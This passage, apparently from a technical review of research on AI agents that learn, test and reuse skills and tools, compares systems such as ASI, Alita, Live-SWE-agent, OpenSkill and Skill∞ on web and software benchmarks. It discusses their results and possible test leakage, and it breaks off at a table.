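The functions enter the library only if the rerun passes three checks. The judge must find that the agent completed the request, the run must call at least one new function, and every function call must change something on the page. These checks are good at catching functions that do nothing, but less good at catching wrong answers, because the judge may pass a failed run.

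### Was it the code or the checking?

Wang and colleagues compared ASI with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), a 2024 method by three of the same four researchers. AWM also learns from requests, but it stores its skills as written workflows, which the harness places in the model's context. It doesn't test these workflows by running them. On WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 32.7% of tasks without learning, 36.3% with AWM and 40.4% with ASI.

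ASI both checks its skills and stores them as programs, so this comparison can't show which of the two helped. The researchers tried to separate the two effects on the shopping site.

| How the agent kept its skills | Success on the shopping site |
|---|---|
| Unchecked text in its context | 32.6% |
| Checked programs in its context, for reference only | 36.4% |
| Checked text in its context | 39.0% |
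| Checked programs that it could call | 40.1% |

The second arrangement did poorly partly because the agent kept trying to call programs that it could only read. Rewriting the same programs as text fixed this. With checked skills stored as text, the agent scored only 1.1 points lower than with checked skills stored as callable programs. With unchecked text, it scored 6.4 points lower than with checked text.

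Checking therefore seems to account for most of the gain, though the test doesn't completely isolate its effect. The checked text began as programs, which tend to cover one clear operation, while AWM's own workflows often mixed several, such as searching for a product and adding it to a wish list. The results are also a little noisy, since AWM scored 34.8% on the same site in the main comparison.

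This result means that storing skills as code is useful largely because the system can run the code to find out whether it works. After that, a written version does nearly as well. But programs save steps, especially on longer jobs. In a task to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, the agent without skills used up its limit of 50 steps, AWM took 27 and ASI took 4.

In *SkillAny*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) later tested both methods with GPT-4.1 on single-site WebArena tasks. An agent without skills scored 28.1%, AWM scored 27.7%, and ASI scored 32.9%. These results fit the view that unchecked workflows add little.

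### When the website changes

A function that depends on particular buttons can stop working when a designer moves them. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they took ASI's functions from WebArena's simulated shop to the website of the retailer Target. The product search function worked, but the sorting function did not, because it relied on a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar instead. The agent usually noticed the mismatch and did not use the function.

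Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, a benchmark from October 2026, studied what happens when a site changes after an agent has learned it. The benchmark has 355 tasks on private copies of GitLab (code hosting), Magento (shop administration) and WordPress (publishing). Agents learn on one version of a site and then attempt the same tasks under three kinds of change:

- **A new version or theme.** GitLab goes from version 12 to 16, Magento from 1.9 to 2.4, and WordPress gets a different theme, so menus, pages and buttons move.
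- **Altered presentation.** The layout stays broadly the same, but the styling changes, along with the hidden labels that programs use to find elements.
- **An interruption.** A pop-up covers the page until the agent dismisses it.

The researchers checked by hand that every task remained possible under every condition. They ran four learning methods with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The fourth method, WALT, builds tools from a website's existing features, such as its search.

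| Method | Original site | Altered presentation | Pop-up | New version | New version and pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1% | 43.4% | 22.5% | 41.3% | 16.9% |
| ASI | 53.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 28.8% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 43.5% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 19.1% |

Every change lowered every method's success rate. With the new version, WALT's rate fell by about 6 points, AWM's by 9 and ASI's by 12, while SkillWeaver lost half of its successes. A single pop-up lowered every method's rate more than a major redesign did.

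Much of these losses must have a cause other than failure to reuse skills, which is how Chen and colleagues describe them. ASI called a learned function only about once every six tasks (0.16 times per task), and WALT called one even less often. Functions used so rarely can't explain a drop from 53.7% to 24.4%. A pop-up also blocks ordinary clicks, and AWM, which has no functions to break, lost about as much as ASI. The comparison needed an agent without skills to show how much any agent loses when a site changes.

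The case against stored functions is stronger for SkillWeaver, which called them more than once per task. It called them even more often on the new versions, and only 2% of the calls failed with an error. Most of its functions apparently still ran but no longer helped much.

Two failures show how a learned skill can mislead an agent. In one Magento task, ASI had to find the total of the last five completed orders. It did so in five steps on the original version, but on the new one it immediately answered with an outdated figure, without looking for the page where the orders now were. In another task, a filter menu looked like a table heading in the new version, and the agent repeated the failing action until it ran out of steps.

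### Choosing what the page allows

One remedy is to relearn the skills after each redesign. Chen and colleagues tested one that takes less work and leaves the skill library unchanged, called Masked Prior-Guided Candidate Reranking (MPCR). At each step the model proposes up to two actions, which can be function calls or ordinary clicks. The harness checks them against the current page, for example to confirm that a button is present and not covered, and the model then picks the more workable one.

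With GPT-5 mini using ASI's library, replacing ASI's usual way of choosing with MPCR raised average success across all six conditions from 37.9% to 41.3%. The gain was largest when a pop-up appeared on the original site. There, success rose from 26.7% to 33.2%, recovering about a quarter of the drop the pop-up had caused.

MPCR barely helped with redesigns. ASI had lost ten points on the new versions in this test, and MPCR recovered half a point, so an agent that has learned an old layout still has to learn the new one. MPCR also added 3.9 points on the original site, where nothing had changed, so much of its benefit seems to come from choosing actions more carefully in general.

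The paper also proves an upper bound on regret for an idealised version of the method that estimates how the site behaves from a sliding window of recent tasks. Regret is the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy for each task's conditions. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem, regret after K tasks is at most on the order of K^(2/3) × (V + 1)^(1/3), where V is the total change in the site over those tasks.

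Dividing by K gives an average shortfall per task of about ((V + 1)/K)^(1/3). If a site changes once and then stays the same, V stops growing and the average shrinks towards zero. If it changes by a similar amount before every task, V grows as fast as K and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement, because recent experience is useful only if the site stays the same for long enough. The proof also assumes a limited set of possible situations and a window length chosen with V known in advance, so it doesn't guarantee anything about MPCR on a real website.

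### Taking skills to unrelated websites

SkillMigrator, the system in *Beyond Domains*, transfers skills between otherwise unrelated sites by using similarities between their pages. For example, a form for posting to a forum and a form for reviewing a product both have a title, a body and a submit button, though the title and body may be labelled "Summary" and "Review" on the product form.

Each stored skill has a one-sentence purpose, a general plan such as "fill these fields, then submit", a list of the fields with synonyms for their names, and an outline of the page where the agent learned it. The outline is a tree of the page's elements. To choose a skill for a new page, SkillMigrator calculates:

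score = α × text similarity + (1 − α) × layout similarity

Text similarity compares the current subtask and page with the description of the skill. Layout similarity depends on how many insertions, deletions and replacements are needed to turn one page's tree into the other's. He and colleagues set α to 0.6. If no skill scores at least 0.20, the agent works without one. Otherwise the program matches the values in the request to the skill's fields, and those fields to boxes on the new page, without using the language model to plan each click.

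SkillMigrator was tested on Mind2Web, a benchmark whose hardest part uses kinds of website absent from the training material. GPT-4.1 without skills succeeded on 62.3% of these tasks and averaged 8.0 model-chosen actions per success. With a skill library fixed in advance, SkillMigrator succeeded on 59.4% and averaged 6.6 actions. When it could also learn new skills during the test, it reached 63.0% and 6.2 actions, but part of that result comes from experience on the new sites.

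So transfer in the strict sense made the agent quicker but slightly less successful. The saving may matter to a company that pays for every model call, but it isn't evidence that practice on one kind of site enables an agent to do things on another that it couldn't do before.

*WEBXSKILL* reports more encouraging results with written guidance. Each of its skills contains a program and an explanation of every step. The researchers tested skills from WebArena's simulated sites on eleven live ones, giving GPT-5 the explanations but not the programs. It succeeded on 85.1% of tasks, compared with 71.9% without skills. Guidance from the live sites themselves did no better, at 82.7%.

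If guidance from elsewhere works as well as guidance about the site itself, what transfers is probably general advice, such as how to search and filter a catalogue. On a second benchmark of live sites, guidance from elsewhere again beat having no skills, according to all three judges. Its advantage over a simple agent that chooses several actions at a time was less certain, because one judge scored the simple agent slightly higher.

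### Learning from parts of an attempt

SkillWeaver and ASI decide what to keep based on whether the agent completed a task. A long attempt may contain several useful pieces, and Li and colleagues designed SkillAny to extract them. After a successful attempt, SkillAny cuts the record into overlapping stretches of two to five actions, and a model turns the reusable ones into functions with descriptions. SkillAny then tests these functions much as ASI does.

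SkillAny also chooses skills at every step, whereas ASI and AWM generally choose a set at the start of a task. It compares its skill descriptions with the request and a summary of the current page, then offers the agent five skills that aren't near-duplicates. With GPT-4.1, it completed about 37.5% of single-site WebArena tasks, compared with 28.1% for an agent without skills.

Both changes were necessary. On the shopping site, short skills scored 27.4% when the harness chose them once and 34.6% when it chose at every step. Skills that covered a whole task gained little from the extra choices, scoring 30.8% and 31.6%. Short skills did less well on the code-hosting site, where a method that retrieves past experiences scored higher. Li and colleagues suggest that operations such as merging code depend on what happened earlier in the task, which a short skill leaves out.

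SkillAny still learns only from attempts that its judge accepts. If an agent finds the right order and then reports the wrong total, SkillAny discards the successful search along with the mistake.

*DRIVE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to learn from failed attempts. A language model reads the record of an attempt and judges whether the same plan could have worked with different actions on the page. If so, as may be the case when an agent keeps clicking a button behind a pop-up, DRIVE treats the failure as an interaction error and produces a function for handling the page. If the plan itself was wrong, DRIVE writes a lesson that describes the mistake, a better approach and a way to check for the mistake next time. The lessons can apply to many sites, whereas the functions suit particular kinds of page.

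DRIVE succeeded on 52.8% of tasks across WebArena's five kinds of site, 7.3 points more than the same agent without skills. That gain reflects everything it learned from both successes and failures, so it doesn't show how much the failures contributed. The diagnosis is also a weak point, because the model judges from the record what different actions would have led to and doesn't try them. A wrong diagnosis can put a bad lesson in the library.

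## Alita: finding code on the web and building a tool for the task at hand

SkillWeaver turns successful clicks into functions, which mostly save an agent from repeating steps it could already carry out. Alita, a general-purpose agent, can also handle tasks that need an ability it lacks, such as reading a kind of file that none of its programs can open. It searches the web for suitable code, builds a tool from it and uses the tool to finish the task. Qiu, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave Alita only a few general tools because nobody can predict every tool an assistant will need.

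*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) describes an earlier approach, LATM, in which a strong model writes a program for one kind of problem and a cheaper model uses it on later problems of that kind, mainly to save money. According to *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024), GPT-4 made the tools, and cheaper models using them came close to larger models on six kinds of task, including scheduling meetings. Unlike Alita, LATM did not look for existing code.

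### From a missing ability to a stored tool

Alita consists of a manager agent, which plans the work and writes code, and a web agent, which reads pages and searches Google and GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code.

One question Alita had to answer was what number the narrator of a 360-degree YouTube video mentions directly after dinosaurs first appear. The video is from March 2018, and the narrator is the actor who voiced Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*. Alita could browse the web but had no tool for extracting a video's contents.

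The manager begins with a step called MCP Brainstorming. The model receives the task and a description of what the system can do, and decides whether the task requires anything more. Qiu and colleagues made this a separate step because language models tend to overestimate their abilities. In this case, the model proposed a program to fetch a video's subtitles. The web agent then found `youtube-transcript-api`, an open-source library that downloads transcripts, and the manager wrote a Python function around it, with instructions for installing the library.

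Alita runs each new tool in its own Conda environment, a separate installation with its own libraries. This keeps the libraries of different tools from clashing, but offers little protection against a harmful program from the web, which could still read or change other files on the computer. If setting up the environment fails, Alita tries looser version requirements or fewer libraries, and discards the tool if that fails too. When the code itself fails, the manager can revise it.

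The subtitle function worked, and Alita found the correct answer, 100 million, in the transcript. Because the transcript had no images, the model still had to infer from the narration when the dinosaurs came into view.

Alita then saves the tool using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Each MCP tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs, so any compatible agent can see what it does and call it. An agent with a question about another video could use the subtitle tool without searching GitHub again.

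Before saving a tool, Alita checks that it ran and produced the expected result. This is a weak check for a new tool, since the agent often has no known correct output to compare with.

### Alita on GAIA

The video question comes from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants whose 466 questions have short answers that a program can check. Another question, quoted in Steel.dev's *GAIA*, asks how many people enrolled in a particular 2018 clinical trial on acne. Alita attempted the 165 validation questions, whose answers are public. Running on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, it answered 75.15% correctly in one attempt, and 87.27% when the best of three attempts at each question counted. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.36% in one attempt.

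That comparison doesn't show how much tool building contributed, because the two systems ran on different models. A better comparison is with Open Deep Research, the open-source agent that Qiu and colleagues adapted to make Alita. They removed many of its ready-made tools and added the ability to build new ones. When both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, Open Deep Research answered 36 of the 165 questions and Alita answered 72. This is the paper's best evidence that building tools during a task helps, although the two agents may differ in other ways.

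Alita's performance also depended heavily on the model. It answered 120 questions when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini. A weak model can search GitHub as easily as a strong one, but it is worse at turning what it finds into a working tool.

Alita's score led the field in 2025 but no longer does. The top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated 3 June 2026, scored 93.36% on GAIA's test questions, whose answers are private, so the score isn't directly comparable with Alita's. Most of the leading systems combine models from several companies, and Steel.dev warns that their scores usually can't be credited to any one model.

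Scores also depend heavily on the agent's design. In Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark*, which covers models from 2025 and earlier, Claude Opus 4 answered 57.58% of the validation questions with one design and 30.30% with another. Alita's lead over agents with other designs and other models is therefore weak evidence that tool building itself raises scores.

### Handing the tools to other agents

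Qiu and colleagues also gave Alita's tools to the older Open Deep Research agent, which can't build its own. With the tools, the agent answered 56 questions correctly instead of 46 when running on GPT-4o, and 48 instead of 36 on GPT-4o-mini. Qiu and colleagues emphasise that the smaller model's accuracy tripled on the hardest questions, but the increase was only from one correct answer to three, out of 26 questions.

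A more serious problem with this test is that Alita had built the tools while answering the same GAIA questions. An agent that receives a subtitle tool along with the dinosaur question also gets a strong hint about how to answer it. The experiment shows that the tools work in another harness and with a weaker model, but not that they help with questions Alita has never seen.

*Alita-G*, a follow-up from October 2025, does more to make the tools reusable. The agent attempts a set of tasks several times, and a model rewrites the tools from successful attempts, replacing fixed values with inputs and removing references to the original task. For each new question, the harness then offers the agent the tools whose descriptions and past uses are most similar to the question. Qiu, Qi and colleagues (2025) report that this raised the GAIA score from 75.15% to 83.03%, or 13 more questions answered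 correctly, and cut the use of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) by about 15%.

Alita-G kept tools only from attempts whose answers matched known correct answers. An agent working for a user rarely has correct answers to check against, so it would have to decide for itself which tools to keep.

### Live-SWE-agent: new tools for each software repair

Live-SWE-agent builds its tools while fixing problems in software. It starts with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that only lets a model run ordinary terminal commands. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds instructions on writing tools and a prompt after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. A tool is a script that the model writes to a file and then runs.

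Some of these scripts make common jobs safer. The standard `sed` command reports success even when it can't find the text to replace, so an agent may believe it has fixed a bug when nothing has changed. An editing tool that the model wrote prints a warning in this case. Other scripts suit a single problem. While working on Open Library, a book catalogue, the model wrote a program to display files in MARC, a format for library records, so that it could read the test cases.

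Xia and colleagues compared the two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, using the same models in both.

| Model | Command line only | With tools it builds | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

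Every model gained between three and five percentage points at little extra cost. The advantage was smaller over a harness that already had good tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.8% with Live-SWE-agent, which builds tools during the task. It solved 43.6% with SWE-agent, a much larger harness whose nearly 7,000 lines of code include hand-made tools for viewing and editing files.

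It is less clear that the tools themselves produced the gain. In a test on 50 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without building tools, 64% with an opening instruction to build them, and 76% when the harness also prompted it after every step to consider building one. Yet these reminders only slightly increased the number of tools it built, from 2.92 to 3.28 per problem. Xia and colleagues think the reminders led to tools that fitted the problem better. Stopping to review its progress may also have helped the model directly. Testing this would require a version that prompts the model to reflect but doesn't let it build tools.

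Weak models can do much worse when allowed to build their own tools. GPT-5 nano solved 44% of the same 50 problems with only the command line but 14% with Live-SWE-agent, because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

These results date from late 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified (Digital Applied, 2026), leaving few problems there for better tools to solve. Building tools during a task is still useful elsewhere. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools while playing unfamiliar puzzle games.

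### OpenSkill: building the skill and its test

A software project usually comes with code that an agent can run, and Alita-G had correct answers to compare with. Often, though, an agent has only a request and some files. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls improving under these conditions open-world self-evolution. The agent may consult public sources, such as documentation, papers and code, but it has no example solutions and no feedback on whether its work is correct, so it has to build both a skill and a way to test it.

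OpenSkill starts by writing a research question about the task. A program removes the benchmark's name from the question so that the search won't turn up the answers. A web research agent then produces a background document, which another model uses to plan one to four skills, which consist of written instructions and scripts.

A separate search looks for facts that could reveal a mistake, such as the number of rows in a well-known dataset, the result of a calculation small enough to do by hand, or the output of a published program that does the same job. If a task involves analysing a public dataset, for instance, a test can use the row count to check that the agent loaded all of it.

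The agent then drafts its skills and uses them on the task. A second session of the model, the verifier, inspects the resulting files and writes a program of up to 60 tests. The verifier has no access to the first session's reasoning or code, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistakes. When a test fails, another model classifies the cause as a bug or a gap in the agent's knowledge. The agent fixes bugs itself, and a gap triggers another web search. This continues until every test passes or the agent has used up its retries, normally three.

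Yan and colleagues tested OpenSkill mainly on SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks on which good written skills make a large difference.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Written from the model's own knowledge in one pass | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Best competing automatic method | 34.7% | 33.3% |
| OpenSkill | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Written by human experts | 44.5% | 44.8% |

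OpenSkill's skills nearly matched the experts' skills overall, but not in every field. On manufacturing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero with OpenSkill's skills and 46.7% with the experts'. On health tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 27.9% with OpenSkill's skills, slightly less than with no skills, and 90.0% with the experts'. None of the competing automatic methods searched the web, so the table also doesn't separate the benefit of better information from that of writing tests.

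Yan and colleagues tested web research and the verifier separately and together on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% with no skills, 74.5% with skills written without either feature, 80.6% with web research added, 80.8% with the verifier and 82.7% with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from undoing the harm done by bad skills, and the complete system was only 1.1 points better than using no skills, though the paper concludes that each feature contributes substantially. Allowing up to ten rounds of revision lowered the score to 78.0%, probably because the agent was fitting its skills to flaws in its own tests.

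### How good were the agent's own tests?

On SkillsBench, the verifier passed the work on 58 of 84 tasks, but 25 of those 58 failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the 26 tasks that the verifier failed, eight had succeeded. It was right on about 61% of the tasks, while a verifier that failed everything would have been right on 51%. Yan and colleagues consider this good enough for the tests to control skill building without other feedback, which seems too generous when more than two in five approvals were wrong.

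Many of the verifier's errors were understandable. In 12 of the 25 wrongly approved tasks, the work passed most of the hidden tests, but the benchmark gives no credit unless all of them pass. In another 11, the output had the right form but some wrong content, such as a correctly formatted file with incorrect numbers. The remaining two, on chemical similarity search and code translation, were completely wrong, and the verifier lacked the subject knowledge to detect this.

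The verifier's tests usually checked the right things. On 15 sampled tasks, they covered 120 of the 135 purposes that Claude Opus 4.6 identified in the hidden tests. But a test with the right purpose can still miss an error. For example, a test that only checks whether a total is positive will accept a wrong positive total, and catching that error requires knowing the correct one.

The claim that OpenSkill learns without any feedback on the real task also has one small exception, which the paper mentions in its audit of possible leaks. When the system asks the verifier for deeper tests, it uses a single pass-or-fail signal from the hidden tests. This signal doesn't reveal an answer, but it can show that the agent's own tests have missed something, which an agent outside a benchmark would not find out so easily.

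Building the skills took about 39 minutes and 749,000 tokens per task. That could be worthwhile for a job that comes up every week, but it is a lot for one the agent will do only once.

### Is it learning or looking things up?

A sceptic could say that Alita learned nothing from the dinosaur question. It found and ran code that another programmer had written to download YouTube transcripts, and its weights did not change. If this counts as learning, any successful web search might count too.

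*Phronix* (2026), a paper on a similar tool-building system, replies that an agent that builds a tool can reuse it on the next job, whereas one that uses retrieved knowledge to diagnose a problem produces only an answer. A stored subtitle tool also contains more than the library Alita found, because Alita has already worked out how to install the library, call it and get a usable result.

The reply is right, but only if the agent keeps the tool and uses it again. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), like the survey by Gao and colleagues, counts an agent as self-evolving only if its changes last. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each problem, so it doesn't meet this condition, although Xia and colleagues call it self-evolving. They suggest saving the useful tools as future work.

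Alita and OpenSkill do keep what they build. The experiments show that these tools and skills help with the tasks they were made for, but give little evidence about whether they would help with new ones. Agents were given Alita's tools to answer the same questions Alita had made them for. OpenSkill builds a separate set of skills for each task, practises on that task and then takes a hidden test on it. Yan and colleagues found that the skills also helped weaker models, but again on the same tasks.

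LATM provides better evidence for reuse, since its cheap models applied stored tools to new problems, though only to problems of the same narrow kind. SimSkill's test was broader, and its frozen library helped two of three models with new traffic-simulation tasks. So a tool or procedure that an agent has built and tested can change what the agent can do later. The agent acquires a skill when it can use the tool on another task, whereas finding the code is only lookup. Even then, the agent may have to return to the web, because the subtitle tool will stop working if YouTube changes how it supplies transcripts.

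## Skill files shared between agents: SKILL.md and SkillsBench

Alita stores its tools in a standard format so that other agents can call them. SKILL.md is a similar standard for written procedures. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025, and public collections now list about two million SKILL.md skills. As a result, many agents start a task with procedures that someone else worked out. Researchers have tested how much these procedures help and whether agents can write useful ones themselves.

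### What a skill package contains

A skill package is a folder built around a text file named SKILL.md. The file starts with the skill's name and a short description, followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a skill for splitting a 3D scene into separate files. The instructions explain how to group the objects and set their coordinates, and a bundled script does the export.

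An agent loads a skill in stages. The harness first shows it only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If one looks relevant, the agent opens the full instructions, and it opens the scripts and reference documents only when it needs them. This keeps the context short, but an agent may never open a skill that has a poor description. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a planning skill with correct instructions that agents ignored because of its description, failing every test run. After only the description was rewritten, they passed all five.

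Claude Code, Codex and an open-source harness called OpenCode all load skills in this format.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and 2,014,000 in a later snapshot. On the busiest day, 7 April, people and programs added 33,692. The total overstates the variety because the researchers removed duplicates within each source but not between sources. Most skill packages are simple, and about 60% of a large sample contained only the SKILL.md file.

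Many of these skills get little use. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 113,972 complete entries from two public sites and found that about 43% had fewer than 100 downloads.

### How much do skills written by people help?

SkillsBench measures how much skills help an agent by giving it the same task with and without them. Its current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task comes with data, one or more skills chosen by people, and a program that checks the result. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice and open them itself.

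Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task under each condition. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The researchers also report what share of the remaining failures the skills removed:

g = (success with skills − success without) / (1 − success without)

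This averaged 25.5%, so skills removed about a quarter of the failures.

The gains were largest where the agent lacked a specialised procedure. One task involved comparing hedge funds' holdings across quarterly filings to the US securities regulator. No combination completed it without a skill, but 68.5% of attempts succeeded with one that explained how to find the filings, read their format and compare them. Scores rose by 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics.

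How much skills help also depends on the harness. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in Claude Code (43.0%) and OpenHands, an open-source harness (42.1%). With skills, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

Skills raised scores by an average of 18 or 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, but by 10 points on tasks with four or more. They lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes by steering the agent away from a simpler method that worked.

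The average gain of 16.6 points is probably larger than a typical user would see, because SkillsBench excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. It also used skills of well above average quality, with a mean score of 10.1 on its 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

Some of the skills may also fit their tasks too closely. Li and colleagues required every skill to serve a class of problems and screened out those that gave away solutions. But *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a task, finding the days on which rivers flooded, where three skills together came close to a complete solution. They explained how to download the water levels, gave the exact address of the flood thresholds and included code for counting the days.

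### Skills that agents write before starting

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote a skill, under instructions not to solve the task. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only that skill.

| Model and harness | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
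| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs, most of them chosen because results differed widely between conditions, and found several causes.

In ten of twelve Codex and Gemini runs, the agent never looked at the new skill during the second session. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill took effort away from the task. In one case, the agent had already produced a correct 3D file in the first session but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task.

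Some skills also contained mistakes stated as fact. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and added a conversion. In the next session, the agent used the script without checking it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well, so it is less clear that this was a mistake.

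These causes don't fully explain the loss. A skill can't give an agent worse instructions if the agent never reads it, yet the Codex and Gemini scores fell the most. Missing runs could account for at most one to three points. The result is good evidence that this way of writing skills doesn't help, but weaker evidence that the skills' content was harmful.

The loss was much smaller in the benchmark's February version. According to Jiang and colleagues, that version covered 86 tasks, and agents scored 1.3 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. The models and the writing procedure both changed between versions, so the larger loss in the later version doesn't mean that newer models write worse skills.

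*FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, also found that skills agents wrote for themselves usually didn't help. The agents had to write a skill, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns. The paper suggests that such skills might help more if agents could keep, test and correct them over time.

### Skill∞: practising before the test

Skill∞, from October 2026, gives an agent that chance. Tao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in Codex on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with skills from several sources.

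| Source of the skills | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Agent, before attempting the task | 42.9% |
| SkillCreator, an automated version of Anthropic's skill-writing guide | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original procedure | 55.9% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its improved procedure | 60.7% |

The method starts with a nearly empty skill for each task and improves it in a loop:

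1. One agent attempts a practice task with the current skill.
2. A second agent, the optimiser, reads the record of the attempt and works out why it failed.
3. The optimiser writes one or two new versions of the skill. For each, it states what it expects to improve and what result would prove it wrong.
4. The harness scores the new versions on a separate set of validation tasks.
5. A reviewer with a fresh context rejects versions that change nothing important, that agents never open, or that can't work as written.
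6. The optimiser chooses a version to develop further or stops. It can write at most four new versions per task.

This loop produced the 3D-scene skill. In the first attempt, all 60 parts passed their checks, but a file that combined several parts failed. The optimiser traced the failure to how the agent had grouped the parts and calculated their positions. It added an export script and rules for both steps, and the finished skill passed all five test runs.

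The optimiser's instructions are themselves a skill, which Tao and colleagues call a meta-skill. The same loop can therefore revise them. For this purpose, the score of a meta-skill m is the average improvement it produces across a set Q of practice problems:

score(m) = average over q in Q of [S(final skill for q) − S(starting skill for q)]

One revision to the meta-skill changed how it handled new versions of a skill whose success rate was no better than the old one's. The original meta-skill accepted these versions too readily, while the revised one required evidence of progress on the fault that the change was meant to fix. It accepted 54% of tied versions, compared with 83% before.

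This is a limited form of the recursive self-improvement in the paper's title. The system improved its own method of writing skills, which raised the final score from 55.9% to 60.7%. But the model's weights never changed, and the researchers allowed at most four revisions of the meta-skill.

Skill∞'s lead over skills chosen by people also varied by field. It did much better in mathematics, which had only five tasks, and clearly better in media and software. It did worse in cybersecurity, science and finance, and in finance it scored slightly lower than an agent with no skills. It still led overall by four to five points when the researchers changed the model or the harness.

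### Could the answers have leaked?

The optimiser receives far more help than an ordinary user could give it. It can read the practice tasks' tests and reference solutions, as well as the results of its attempts. In the 3D example, it found the rule for grouping parts in the program that generated the correct files, which its notes cite, so it didn't have to discover the rule by trial and error.

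The practice tasks come from SkillEvolver, an earlier system. Zhang and colleagues generated a practice version of each SkillsBench task with different data and file names, and sometimes a different subject, so an answer copied from practice would fail the real test. But the practice versions keep the form of the tests and the expected output, so an agent can learn what the testing program checks even if it never sees the final answers.

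More seriously, the paper doesn't say where Skill∞ gets the validation tasks it uses to choose between versions of a skill. Zhang and colleagues describe only two versions of each task, one for practice and one for the final test, which they call the validation version. If Tao and colleagues used the validation versions both to choose skills and to test them, their final scores would be too high. They should clarify this, because their 4.3-point lead over skills chosen by people could depend on it.

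They also improved the meta-skill partly by practising on the 3D-scene task, one of the 83. One task is unlikely to change the overall result much, but practising only on tasks outside the 83 would have made the test cleaner.

### Does practice explain the difference?

Practice with feedback probably explains most of the gap between these results and the failures in SkillsBench. Tao and colleagues used one model throughout, and it scored 42.9% with skills written before any attempt and 60.7% with Skill∞, so differences between models can't explain most of the gap.

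SkillEvolver has four agents try the practice task in different ways and writes a skill from the differences between their successes and failures. New agents then use the skill, and SkillEvolver revises the parts that misled them. With Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was 29.9% without skills, 48.2% after the first round and 56.9% after the second.

A control system based on Anthropic's skill-writing guide had the same practice tasks, including their tests and solutions. It tried out its drafts, but its own agents graded them. It reached only 33.9%, despite costing more per task. So access to the solutions was not enough, and the agent also had to learn from attempts graded by the real tests.

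An agent can also learn the wrong rule from practice. In one task, SkillEvolver practised on a medical intake form and learned to leave a field empty if the instructions didn't mention it. The test used a court form on which the agent had to tick "no" for topics the case description left out. The agent passed all four attempts without the skill and failed all five with it. A second round of practice on the medical form reinforced the mistake.

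These experiments show that agents can write skills about as useful as those chosen by people when they have a similar task to practise on and a reliable way to check the result, but many users have neither. OpenSkill came close to matching experts' skills without reference solutions, but it practised on the test task itself, and its own tests often passed incorrect work.

### Searching a collection of 34,000 skills

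SkillsBench gives the agent a few relevant skills, but in practice an agent may have to find them first. Liu and colleagues gathered 34,198 public skills, gave agents tools for searching them, and tested three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
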